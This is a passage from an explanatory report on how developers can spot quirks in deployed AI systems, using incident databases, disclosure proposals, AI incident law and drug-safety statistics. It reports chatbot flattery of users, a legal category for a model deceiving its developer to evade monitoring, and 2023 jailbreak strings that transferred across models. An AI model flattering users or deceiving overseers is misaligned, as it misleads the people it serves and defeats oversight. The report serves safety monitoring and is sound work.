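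The OECD's monitor splits the same quirk between entries and mixes it with other news. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Community Disruption and Safety Incidents in the US* (2025), from October, combines the Atlanta bus with complaints about noisy Waymos in San Francisco. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025), from December, combines the Austin violations with a robotaxi that drove into a police standoff. The articles filed under the December entry also include a market forecast, Elon Musk's claim that Waymo never had a chance against Tesla, and several stories about a man found in a Waymo's trunk. The models labeled the trunk story an incident in some articles and a hazard in another.

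Both databases show that Waymo's cars had a problem with school buses, but neither gives a software version, although that information was public. The recall notice, copied in It's Recalled's *Waymo 5th Generation Ads recalled over injury risk* (2025), covers fifth-generation driving systems with software from before the November 5 release. With that detail and the date of each violation, a reader could begin to separate the violations that the recalled software might explain from those it can't.

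The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* continues the story a year later, treating the opening of the query on November 6, 2026 as a single "no harm" case. Its summary usefully explains that most of the reported incidents came after the fix. But it is based on three news stories and doesn't link to any NHTSA document, and the saved copy provided for one of the stories is of an article about phone chargers.

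### When a database does reveal a flaw

An entry is more likely to describe a flaw if the news coverage was already about one. OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026) describes the closed-freeway problem as a software flaw because journalists were covering a recall. The AI Incident Database also covers the closed-freeway cases in Arizona and California in one entry, correctly dated to the first known event in April.

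Before a recall, the same kind of evidence is easy to miss. In October 2026 a Starship delivery robot entered a crossing on a red light in Tallinn and a city bus hit it. Up to nine passengers were hurt when the bus braked, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Starship blamed the lighting at night, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals. It routed its other robots away from the junction, evidently because it thought they might make the same mistake. The register lists this as a single accident at one junction, so a city with similar crossings would have to read the details to recognize the risk.

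The AI Incident Database's rules can also make evidence of a flaw harder to find. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a recall as a response to the original event in most cases. This prevents double counting, but a recall is often the first public confirmation that every car has the defect, and a reader who skims the list of incidents won't see the recall.

### Why the counts are not rates

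The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, including at least six that involved Waymo and two that involved its competitor Zoox. Waymo has far more cars on the road, and the database doesn't record exposure, such as miles driven, so these counts alone aren't enough to compare how dangerous the two companies' cars are.

The numbers also depend on what editors look for. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that the same batch has a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because news of manipulated election videos there led Atherton to search older local coverage. Many of those cases had received little attention abroad. Atherton and McGregor add that the database probably overrepresents wealthy countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and English-language news. Quirks in a company's internal software, or in a product used mainly by people with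 little access to the press, are less likely to appear.

Automated collection covers more news, but it still depends on journalists, and it creates duplicates. The OECD adds articles to an event for four days and warns that later articles will probably become separate events. The school bus story has been in the news for more than a year, so it could produce many entries. NHTSA's crash files have a similar problem, because a company may file several versions of one report. The OECD monitor's growth rate is also unclear, because the OECD's description of its method gives both 10 and 30 as the average number of new incidents and hazards a day.

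Researchers can still use such data to study news coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the reports in the OECD's monitor into 14 themes and tracks how media attention shifts among them. Reusing the data doesn't remove its gaps, however. A tracker from MIT uses a language model to classify the harm and severity in the AI Incident Database's reports, so a trend that appears in both the tracker and the database isn't independently confirmed.

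*AI Incident Collection*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, recommends collecting small, frequent problems as well as rare, severe ones. That would help with quirks, which often look minor individually. For now, a developer can use the databases mainly to learn about failures in other systems that its own might share. It is unlikely to discover its own quirks there first, because most entries begin with news stories its staff could have read.

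### A proposal for flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues (2025) propose a different kind of record in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by more than 30 researchers in AI, software security and law. They want people outside AI companies to report flaws in general-purpose models much as security researchers report software bugs. The proposal has three parts:

- a standard flaw report that identifies the system and its version, describes the behavior and helps the developer reproduce it
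- disclosure programs that accept many kinds of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules and act in good faith
- a shared system for passing reports to every developer whose models may have the same flaw

The standard report would supply much of what Incident 1300 lacks, and it wouldn't require anyone to be harmed first. An investigator could group reports by version and compare the conditions, whereas a news story may not mention the version or the conditions.

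Legal protection matters because testing a model for flaws can violate its terms of service. A researcher who asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions to see whether it refuses may look just like someone who wants the instructions, and could lose their account or be sued. Critics can reasonably worry that malicious users will claim the same protection. To address this, Longpre and colleagues propose setting rules in advance, for example on how researchers should handle private data.

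Models from different companies often fail in similar ways, so there is a strong case for sharing reports of failures. In 2023, researchers found that strings of apparent gibberish designed to defeat the safeguards of open models also worked, to varying degrees, on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. A report sent only to OpenAI would have left the other companies exposed. But sharing a flaw widely before it is fixed also gives more people a chance to misuse it, so reports should be timed carefully.

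The proposal suits chatbots better than robotaxis. A pedestrian who reports a robotaxi can't repeat the incident the way a chatbot user can rerun a prompt, and can't find out the car's software version. The robotaxi company could fill in the version if the pedestrian gave a time and place.

Companies have adopted parts of the idea. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders for finding certain ways around their models' safeguards, a much narrower category than flaws in general. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programs for other companies, published standard terms that its customers can adopt to promise legal protection for AI research. Several leading labs also agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But the agreement covers member companies and serious risks, so a user's report of an odd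 habit wouldn't normally reach a second lab this way. In November 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that incident reporting schemes were not yet widespread.

### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both require some AI developers to report incidents to the authorities.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
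|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models, since August 2, 2025 | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
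| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring and medical devices | "Serious incidents" | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive cases |

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main requirements to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty to report incidents will probably have little effect on those systems before the new dates.

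California sets a very high threshold for a critical safety incident. Three of the four categories require harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, through certain dangers such as help with biological weapons. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

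The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

ChatGPT's goblins would not meet either definition, no matter how many answers they appeared in. Flattery could lead to a reportable incident in the EU if it contributed to a user's death, but the same flattery in millions of other conversations would not have to be reported. Even that death probably wouldn't qualify in California, because flattery is neither a loss of control nor one of the listed catastrophic dangers.

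Some quirks that look harmless could still meet the EU's test, because a breach of fundamental rights counts even if nobody is injured. For example, a hiring tool might give slightly lower scores to applicants with certain surnames. No single score would look alarming, but the pattern could amount to illegal discrimination. The provider could notice it only by comparing scores across many applicants.

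Waymo's school bus violations would fall outside both laws. SB 53 applies to very large general-purpose models, and the EU regulates self-driving cars mainly through its vehicle rules. Reports under SB 53 won't add much to the public databases. They go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests, although the office must publish anonymized summaries every year from 2027. The office must also let the public report critical safety incidents, but an odd habit in a chatbot wouldn't qualify on its own.

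## How can a real pattern be told from noise in voluntary reports?

Drug regulators have worked for decades with the kind of evidence that a fleet's developer gets from user complaints. Doctors, patients and drug companies report suspected side effects, and regulators collect the reports in large databases. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) explains that these databases contain little information on how many people took each drug and none on similar people who took no drug. Regulators therefore can't use the databases to calculate how often a drug causes a side effect. Instead, they check whether the side effect makes up an unusually large share of the drug's reports, a method called disproportionality analysis.

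### Comparing shares of reports

In an invented example, a chatbot developer has 20,000 complaints, 2,000 of them about a new release. The developer sorts all the complaints by release and by whether they mention flattery.

| | Mention flattery | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New release | 40 (a) | 1,960 (b) | 2,000 |
| Other releases | 60 (c) | 17,940 (d) | 18,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares flattery's share of complaints in the two rows:

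[a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 2% ÷ 0.33% = 6.0

The reporting odds ratio divides the odds that a complaint about the new release mentions flattery by the same odds for other releases:

(a / b) ÷ (c / d) ≈ 6.1

The results are close because flattery accounts for a small share of complaints in both rows. The 95% interval for the proportional ratio is:

exp[ln 6.0 ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d))]

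The square root is about 0.203, so the interval runs from 4.0 to 8.9. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 1/40 and 1/60 terms, so collecting thousands more complaints about other things would hardly narrow the interval.

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) introduced a screening rule that drug-safety researchers still use. A combination passes if it has at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts are from what we would expect if release and type of complaint were unrelated. If they were unrelated, chance would produce a value of 4 or more a little under 5% of the time. In the example, chi-squared is about 97, so flattery passes easily.

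### Steadying small counts

Ratios are unstable when counts are small. Suppose that a developer expects 0.1 complaints about invented quotations from a little-used release, based on how common such complaints are overall, and receives one. That is ten times the expected number, but a single user produced it. Bayesian methods start from the assumption that most combinations of product and complaint are unremarkable, and move away from it only as evidence accumulates. One simple version, which researchers used in *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, adds 0.5 to both counts:

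(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)

This shrinks the ratio toward 1, and it does so most when there are few reports.

| Observed | Expected | Plain ratio | Shrunk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 4 | 10 | 9.0 |

More elaborate methods, such as the Gamma-Poisson Shrinker that Tan and colleagues describe, use the whole table of products and complaints to estimate how much shrinkage to apply. *Vehicle Consumer Complaint Reports Involving Severe Incidents* applies such a method to 67,201 NHTSA complaints about injuries and deaths, and identifies several car models with unusually many reports of a particular defect. With shrinkage, though, a real but rarely reported quirk takes longer to stand out.

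### What a high ratio does not prove

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) calls an unusually high share of reports a "signal of disproportionate reporting". The term is suitably cautious, because the drug may not have caused the reported problem.

A ratio can be high because other complaints have become rarer. Suppose the new release in the example had served two thirds as many conversations as all the other releases combined. Its 40 flattery complaints are two thirds of the other releases' 60, so users would have complained about flattery at the same rate on both. The ratio would be 6.0 only because the new release drew so few other complaints, perhaps because it had fixed a common crash.

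The people using each product may also differ. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* that diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis, so reports of pancreatitis can accumulate for a diabetes drug that doesn't cause it. Similarly, a release that attracts people who want advice about their lives will probably get more complaints about flattery than one that programmers use for debugging.

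Chance also produces high ratios if a developer makes enough comparisons. A developer who checks 50 releases for 200 types of complaint makes 10,000 comparisons. If each had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 250 would be false alarms.

When Evans and colleagues tested their rule on 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain, 481 combinations passed. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patient's disease, and 17%, or about 82, needed further evaluation. This usefully reduces the work if somebody then evaluates those that remain, but researchers often don't. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for follow-up studies of 56 suspected side effects that other researchers had identified through this kind of analysis and published. They found none that confirmed a suspicion. In one case, miscarriage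 with antiviral drugs, a later study found no link between the drugs and bad birth outcomes.

### Why most cases go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) is a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries that searched intensively for side effects and estimated what share had never reached a reporting system. The median estimate was 94%, and it was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions. At 94%, each report represents about 17 side effects. But the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%, or about 6 to 50 side effects per report.

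Under-reporting distorts a ratio less than it distorts a count. If users reported half as many cases of flattery on every release, the counts in the example would fall to 20 and 30, but the odds ratio would still be 6.1. It would also stay the same if users of the new release complained half as much about everything. The ratio becomes misleading when users' willingness to report one particular problem differs between releases.

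In forum posts about a model, users mostly under-report behavior that they like or don't notice, such as the milder flattery of March 2025. Drivers similarly under-report brief slowdowns that they consider normal.

### Surges after publicity

Publicity can make people report a particular problem more readily. In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found that the national reporting center received an average of six reports a month about the new generic before any media coverage. During four months in 2018 when television news ran stories about patients' bad experiences, it received an average of 79 a month. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the stories mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month.

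MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect are more likely to feel it or blame the drug for it. Some patients may instead have learned from the news that they could report a problem they already had. Either way, reports surged after the broadcasts rather than after the switch the year before.

If a popular post shows a chatbot praising a terrible business plan, other users will look for flattery in their own conversations and post what they find. Complaints about Tesla's phantom braking rose in the same way after NHTSA opened its investigation. Publicity about one product can also increase reports about similar ones. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of statins, where reports of muscle damage may have risen for the whole class after one drug, cerivastatin, left the market. A scandal about one company's chatbot could likewise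 raise complaints about its competitors' models.

One check is to recalculate the ratio using only reports from before the publicity. A pattern that was already there is more convincing, although there may be too few early reports to show it.

### Heavier reporting of new products

Reports about a drug sometimes peak in the first 18 months after its approval, though Cutroneo and colleagues caution that this isn't true of all drugs. Doctors may also give a new drug to patients with more severe disease, who would have had more problems on any treatment.

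Comparing reports from a release's first month with those from the first month of earlier releases is fairer than comparing them with the earlier releases' whole history, because people report different things when a system is new to them. Chatbot users pay most attention to a model's tone just after a release, when they still remember the previous one, and they often try the new model on tasks that earlier models failed. When robotaxis arrive in a new city, residents may report hesitant stops that people in San Francisco no longer bother to mention.

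### One loud complaint can hide another

Suppose the new release in the example also had an outage, which brought in 18,000 more complaints. Flattery would then account for 40 of 20,000 complaints about that release, or 0.2%, and the proportional ratio would fall from 6.0 to 0.6. Drug-safety researchers call this masking. The developer could undo it by removing the outage complaints and recalculating. Similarly, hundreds of complaints about robotaxis honking at night could hide a few about robotaxis entering closed lanes.

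A comparison group can also mask a problem if it includes a product well known for it. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, methylphenidate accounted for 51.3% of the reports in the comparison pool. Comparing the other drugs with methylphenidate alone amplified their signals 4.8-fold, though part of that increase may reflect the different comparison. According to the study, serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. However, rare events are often the ones a developer most needs to find.

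### Duplicates

A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same side effect, according to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*. Online, one screenshot of a strange answer can appear in a dozen threads. If the 40 flattery complaints in the example came from 8 users who each posted five times, removing the 32 extra posts would reduce the ratio to 1.2, with an interval of about 0.6 to 2.6, and there would no longer be a signal.

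Programs can find duplicate reports by matching dates, accounts, images and wording, but Cutroneo and colleagues warn that some duplicates will probably remain and recommend looking at the reports themselves. Careless matching can also remove reports of separate incidents. For example, seven brief complaints about the Waymo cars that entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in May 2026 could easily have looked like one incident. Duplicates are worth keeping in a linked file, since a rider and a bystander may describe different parts of the same event.

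### Organized campaigns

Some people look for cases to report. *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (2013) examines reports the FDA received about isotretinoin, an acne drug that some studies had linked to bowel disease. Lawyers submitted 87.8% of the reports of bowel disease in people taking the drug (1,944 of 2,214), but only 3.6% of reports about all drugs. The lawyers' reports inflated the signal by an estimated factor of 5.82.

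Many of these reports may describe real patients who took the drug and became ill. But lawyers search for people with that combination, and they have no reason to report patients who took isotretinoin and developed something else. Gupta, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Isotretinoin Does Not Increase the Risk of Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, later compared 61,894 acne patients who had taken the drug with the same number of similar patients who had not. Bowel disease was no more common among those who had taken it (hazard ratio 0.88, interval 0.49 to 1.57), though the data don't exclude a moderate increase in risk.

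The number of complaints can reflect how well a group is organized, even if every complaint is true. People campaigning to bring back a retired chatbot might write hundreds of posts that call its replacement cold, many in similar words. A neighborhood group that opposes robotaxis might ask its members to report every car that stops in the street. A developer can check whether the pattern remains after excluding reports from organized groups, but should still investigate any specific behavior those reports describe.

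### Watching for a change over time

A ratio calculated once a year could miss a quirk that appeared last month. A cumulative-sum chart can pick up a modest but lasting rise by adding up small excesses from week to week. Suppose that a developer normally receives about 10 flattery complaints a week. Each week it adds the new count to a running score and subtracts 12, a little more than the normal number, but never lets the score fall below zero:

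new score = max(0, old score + complaints − 12)

An alarm goes off when the score reaches 15.

| Week | Complaints | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 | 9 |
| 6 | 17 | 14 |
| 7 | 16 | 18 |

The chart raises an alarm in week 7. A rule requiring 20 complaints in one week would have missed the rise. The score was last at zero in week 2, which suggests the change began around then. A lower threshold would catch changes sooner but cause more false alarms. If the number of users is growing, the developer should chart complaints per million conversations, or the score will climb even if the model hasn't changed.

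An alarm is more useful if the developer can compare its timing with a list of changes. In February 2011 the manufacturer of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed its formula in Israel. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* reports that doctors and pharmacists began hearing about hormone problems but didn't connect them with the change because they didn't know about it. Similar changes in Denmark and New Zealand had already led to hundreds of reports, but the manufacturer had not properly passed on that information. Chatbot users are in the same position as those doctors and pharmacists when a developer changes the chatbot without announcing it.

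The comparison should use the date of each incident, since people may report it weeks later. Staged releases make this comparison a much stronger test. If half the fleet gets an update on March 1 and the other half on March 15, a quirk caused by the update should start two weeks later in the second half. A surge in reports caused by a news story would probably begin in both halves at once.

### Finding patterns in the text

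The methods so far assume that the complaints are already sorted by type, which text analysis can do. *Leveraging Unstructured Data to Detect Emerging Reliability Issues* (2016) proposes grouping complaints by topic and watching each topic for an increase. *Text mining to decipher free-response consumer complaints* (2014) groups NHTSA complaints by words that tend to occur together, and finds eight clusters among the fatal incidents and six among those with injuries. Complaints rose around the Firestone tire recall and Toyota's recall for unintended acceleration, possibly in part because of the publicity. The air bag clusters for fatal and nonfatal incidents had the same most frequent words but described different circumstances, so an engineer still has to read some of the complaints.

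*A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, by Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether complaints can anticipate recalls. Some of the researchers work for the company DrivePulse. The team analyzed about 2.05 million NHTSA complaints from 1995 to 2025 and about 25,000 posts from two car-repair forums. For each combination of car model and part, such as the Chevrolet Cobalt's electrical system, their program scores how unusual the complaints are and flags an event if the score stays high over 180 days. A language model then summarizes the complaints in each event.

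When tested on GM's faulty ignition switches, the defect that NHTSA's staff had failed to recognize, the program flagged electrical problems in 19 of the 24 recalled models, on average 7.4 years before the recall. None of these events came from the forum posts.

That result is impressive, but it comes from one famous case, and the researchers acknowledge they don't know how well the program works in general. They counted an event if it involved the electrical system and its summary contained the word "ignition", which can also describe other faults. The program flagged 15,490 events in NHTSA's data across 1,882 models, about eight per model, and half lasted longer than 14 months. Many models that never had the faulty switch may therefore have had a similar event at some point. To show that the warnings were specific to the faulty switch, Jones and colleagues would need to report how many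 did.

They also doubt other studies that report high accuracy in predicting recalls, because some of those studies split their data at random into training and test sets. A model could then learn from complaints made after the recalls it was supposed to predict.

Reviews on shopping sites can also contain early warnings. *Identifying leading indicators of product recalls from online reviews* (2017) cites a December 2010 review of a stroller that "fell apart" in under four months. The stroller was recalled over its front wheels 19 months after the review. But such a review is easy to pick out once the recall is known, and a developer would have to find it beforehand among thousands of other bad reviews.

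### How far does the comparison with drugs hold?

An AI developer has better data than a drug regulator. It knows when each release went out, can usually find out which version produced a reported answer, and can get the exposure from its logs. Suppose the new release in the flattery example had 2 million conversations and the others had 30 million. Users would then have complained about flattery 20 times per million conversations on the new release and twice per million on the others, a tenfold difference. With the exposure assumed earlier, the same table of complaints gave no difference.

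The developer can then search a sample of conversations for flattery, so that the findings don't depend on who complains. Patients' health records are a partial equivalent in medicine. *Investigating the Detection of Adverse Drug Events* (Reps, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2013) applied methods designed for voluntary reports to records from British general practices. Its results suggest that the records may reveal side effects that the reports had missed.

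But AI models don't stay the same for years, as drugs usually do. Suppose that a release receives 100 complaints a week and flattery's share of them has doubled from 0.33% to 0.67%. To compare it with the other releases in the example, the developer would need about 10 flattery complaints before the 95% interval excluded 1. Those would take about 15 weeks to arrive, and by then the release may no longer be in use. The 180-day window that worked for GM's ignition switches would be too long for most chatbots. Combining releases that share a training method or system prompt would give larger counts but make it harder to tell when a quirk began.

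Drug regulators also have a standard dictionary of medical terms. No comparable dictionary exists for the behavior of chatbots or robotaxis, so the developer has to decide whether "too nice", "agrees with everything" and "stopped correcting me" are one type of complaint or three. Dividing complaints too finely may leave each category with too few reports to stand out, while grouping them too broadly may hide a new quirk among many old complaints.

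The classic rule's minimum of three cases is also less suitable for a fleet. One illness in a patient who took a drug could be a coincidence, and a regulator can't check whether that patient would have become ill without it. But a robotaxi company can match a single video to the car's logs and replay the scene in simulation.

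## How should a developer triage weak reports?

Two complaints about the same odd behavior are too few for the ratios that drug regulators use, but a developer still has to decide what to do with them. Triage means deciding which reports to investigate, in what order and how urgently. AI developers have mostly published accounts of particular cases, so a general procedure has to combine the steps they describe with practice from other fields. One useful guide is Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter for the engineers who keep its online services running.

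| Step | What companies have described | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Record the report | Google opens a ticket for every issue | Keep what the person saw apart from their explanation |
| Try to reproduce it | Anthropic used its own tests and its staff's daily work | Choose the number of attempts beforehand |
| Search the logs | OpenAI counted creature words in ChatGPT's answers | Don't rely on the system's own labels for what happened |
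| Estimate the rate | OpenAI compared word use before and after a release | Divide by the relevant exposure and allow for small counts |
| Compare slices | OpenAI compared personalities, Anthropic compared products | Start with the slices that changed recently |
| Decide | Waymo restricted freeway driving, OpenAI rolled back an update | Agree in advance who may take each decision |

### From one report to a rate

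According to Google, a good report describes what the person expected, what happened instead and, if possible, how to reproduce it. Many Google teams discourage people from taking problems directly to an engineer they know, because other engineers can't see those reports and a few well-known colleagues end up with most of the work.

AI developers also need details that most forms leave out. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, the person's location and whether the person used the website, the API or another company's product. Most of the systems have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Longer forms speed up triage but discourage people from reporting, and the surveyed forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. A developer can avoid much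 of this trade-off by filling in the version and settings itself. An in-app report can include them automatically, and a robotaxi company can look them up if a bystander gives a time and place.

The next step is to repeat the situation in the user's setup, including the same version and settings. After differences between builds of Claude Code helped to hide a fault in 2026, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public build. One failure to reproduce a quirk means little. If a prompt triggers the quirk in 1 of 20 answers, 20 attempts will all miss it about 36% of the time, and 60 attempts will all miss it about 5% of the time.

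A developer can check logs to see whether the same thing happened to people who didn't report it. Searching footage from near known bus stops at school hours would also find school buses that the cars failed to recognize, but the developer would have more footage to check.

With only a few cases, a simple division of events by exposure is unreliable, and if there are no events it gives a rate of zero. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which draws on BMW's work on partly automated cars, adds one event to the count:

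(events + 1) / exposure

If a car's lane detection has worked for 2,000 hours without a failure, the formula gives one failure per 2,000 hours. The framework similarly treats one report in ten years of a tree falling onto a German highway as one tree every five years. The rule of three gives a more cautious upper limit of three failures per 2,000 hours and is the better choice if a failure could kill someone. Neither method corrects for events that the log search missed.

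Comparing slices can then narrow down the cause. Anthropic says that in spring 2026 it could immediately confirm its API was unaffected, which left the products built around the models as possible causes. Google's engineers made a similar check when one app on its App Engine service became nearly ten times slower. Other apps on the same infrastructure were running normally, so a general fault was unlikely. The engineers also looked for recent changes, which Google recommends as a starting point because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it.

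### Why severity comes before frequency

A developer can often judge from a single report how bad a behavior would be if the report were true, but estimating how often it happens may take weeks. If a rider says that a robotaxi drove toward a child, somebody should check the car's records that day, even if it later proves to be the only case. A harmless quirk, such as a chatbot mentioning goblins too often, can wait a few days even if it is common.

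Software security teams work in a similar order. CISA (2022), the US cybersecurity agency, sorts newly discovered software weaknesses into four levels of response. "Track" means no action is needed yet, and "Track*" calls for closer monitoring. "Attend" involves supervisors and a faster fix than usual, and "Act" involves senior leaders and a fix as soon as possible. The level depends on whether attackers are already using the weakness, whether they could automate an attack, how much control they would gain and how much harm would follow. A weakness that nobody has exploited can still reach "Attend" if attackers could automate an attack that would probably kill several people.

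CISA's analysts can't answer "unknown" to any of these questions. They choose the most reasonable value based on past events, and revise it if they learn more. People who tested an early version of FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, complained that it lacked an "unknown" option. It makes sense to give that option to reporters but not to analysts. A rider who has to name a software version will guess or give up, but if the triage team leaves the severity blank, the report may sit in a queue for weeks.

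When thousands of cars share a policy, a developer should investigate reports on weaker evidence than it would for a single car, because one investigation can prevent the same mistake in all of them. It shouldn't similarly require less evidence to take the cars off the road, because that decision also affects the whole fleet.

A developer could adapt CISA's levels as follows.

| Decision | When it fits | Who could take it |
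|---|---|---|
| Watch | The behavior is mild and the logs show no similar cases | The person who reads the report |
| Investigate | The behavior would be serious if real, or several cases match | The triage team, which tells a supervisor |
| Restrict | Serious harm is plausible in a slice the developer can close off | The engineer on duty |
| Roll back | The timing points to a release, and the previous version is safer overall | The engineer on duty |
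| Stop | Deaths or serious injuries are plausible, and no smaller step would prevent them | The engineer on duty, but only senior leaders may restart the service |

### What does a day's delay cost?

Suppose that a developer thinks a report has a 5% chance of describing a real quirk. A real quirk would cause 100 events a day, each doing $200 of harm. The expected cost of waiting a day is:

0.05 × 100 × $200 = $1,000

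If an engineer can search the logs this afternoon for $500, the search is worth doing today. A restriction that costs $5,000 a day in lost business is not yet worthwhile. A real quirk would do $20,000 of harm a day, so even a restriction that prevented all of it would pay for itself only if the chance of a real quirk were above 25%.

The search can push the estimate past that point. Suppose it finds similar cases 80% of the time when a quirk is real and misleading matches 10% of the time when it isn't.

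| Stage | Chance that the quirk is real | Expected cost of a day's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 5% | $1,000 |
| After a search that finds similar cases | 30% | $5,900 |
| After a search that finds nothing | 1.2% | $230 |

If the search finds similar cases, the developer should restrict the service while investigating further. If not, the developer can keep the report on file and wait.

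These sums can mislead, because an average may leave out the worst outcome. If 1 event in 10,000 killed someone, and the developer valued a life at $10 million, the expected cost of a day's delay would rise from $1,000 to $6,000. The restriction would then be worth imposing before anyone had searched the logs. But anyone can justify any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster, so the triage team should ask how the reported behavior could plausibly lead to the harm.

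The 5% is also usually a guess. A developer can improve its guesses by writing them down and later checking how many of the reports it rated at 5% turned out to be real. The daily cost may change too. A growing fleet causes more events each day, and a quirk can spread to a new model if training starts before anyone finds the cause, as happened with GPT-5.5 and the goblins. The answer also depends on whose losses the developer counts. If a quirk costs users $200 each time but costs the developer only a $5 refund, a developer that counts only its own losses will underestimate the cost of waiting.

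### Should the developer act before it knows the cause?

Engineers who run large websites often argue for acting before finding the cause. Google tells its engineers that in a major outage they should ignore the instinct to look for the cause and instead get the system working as well as possible, while saving the logs for later. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, recommends preparing measures that engineers can use against many kinds of failure without fully understanding the problem, such as returning to an earlier version or moving traffic elsewhere. Mace would judge a team by how quickly it stops the harm, because making people find causes faster is very hard.

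In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt and then rolled back the update that made it flatter users, before fully working out the cause. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in 2026 before fixing its software.

The case for waiting is that a hasty remedy can do more harm than the problem. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) describes a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, during which engineers tried a risky way of reducing the load on the system. It failed to end the outage and set off further failures. Walcer and colleagues conclude that engineers should use riskier remedies only for more severe outages, and should practice their remedies beforehand. Mace agrees about practice, and notes that far too many teams discover they have no safe way back to an earlier version only when they need one.

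The previous version may also be worse. Suppose a new robotaxi release causes 100 harmful events a day that the old one didn't, but prevents 150 equally harmful ones. Rolling it back would add a net 50 harmful events a day, even if the report about the new quirk were correct. A developer that looks only at the reported behavior would miss this, because nobody reports the events that the new release prevented.

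Much of the disagreement comes from the kinds of problems each side has in mind. In an outage, engineers know that something is badly wrong, and the previous version was usually working an hour earlier. With a weak report, they can't be sure that anything is badly wrong or that the previous version was better. Some quirks have been in the policy for years or have grown over several releases, so there is no good earlier version to return to. For these, restricting the affected slice is usually better than a rollback because it leaves the rest of the service unchanged.

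Rolling back a release before collecting more evidence therefore makes most sense when the possible harm is serious, the behavior began soon after the release, and engineers have recently tested the rollback process. If the behavior is mild, the developer should leave the release in place while it collects evidence, because a rollback removes the conditions that engineers need to study. Rolling back only some of the cars can also serve as an experiment. If the behavior stops on those cars and continues on the others, the release probably caused it.

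### Who should read the reports, and who may stop a release?

Aviation has learned from weak reports for decades. In October 1974 United Airlines had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but shared it only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that pilots, controllers, mechanics and others could report such problems confidentially. By the end of 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports.

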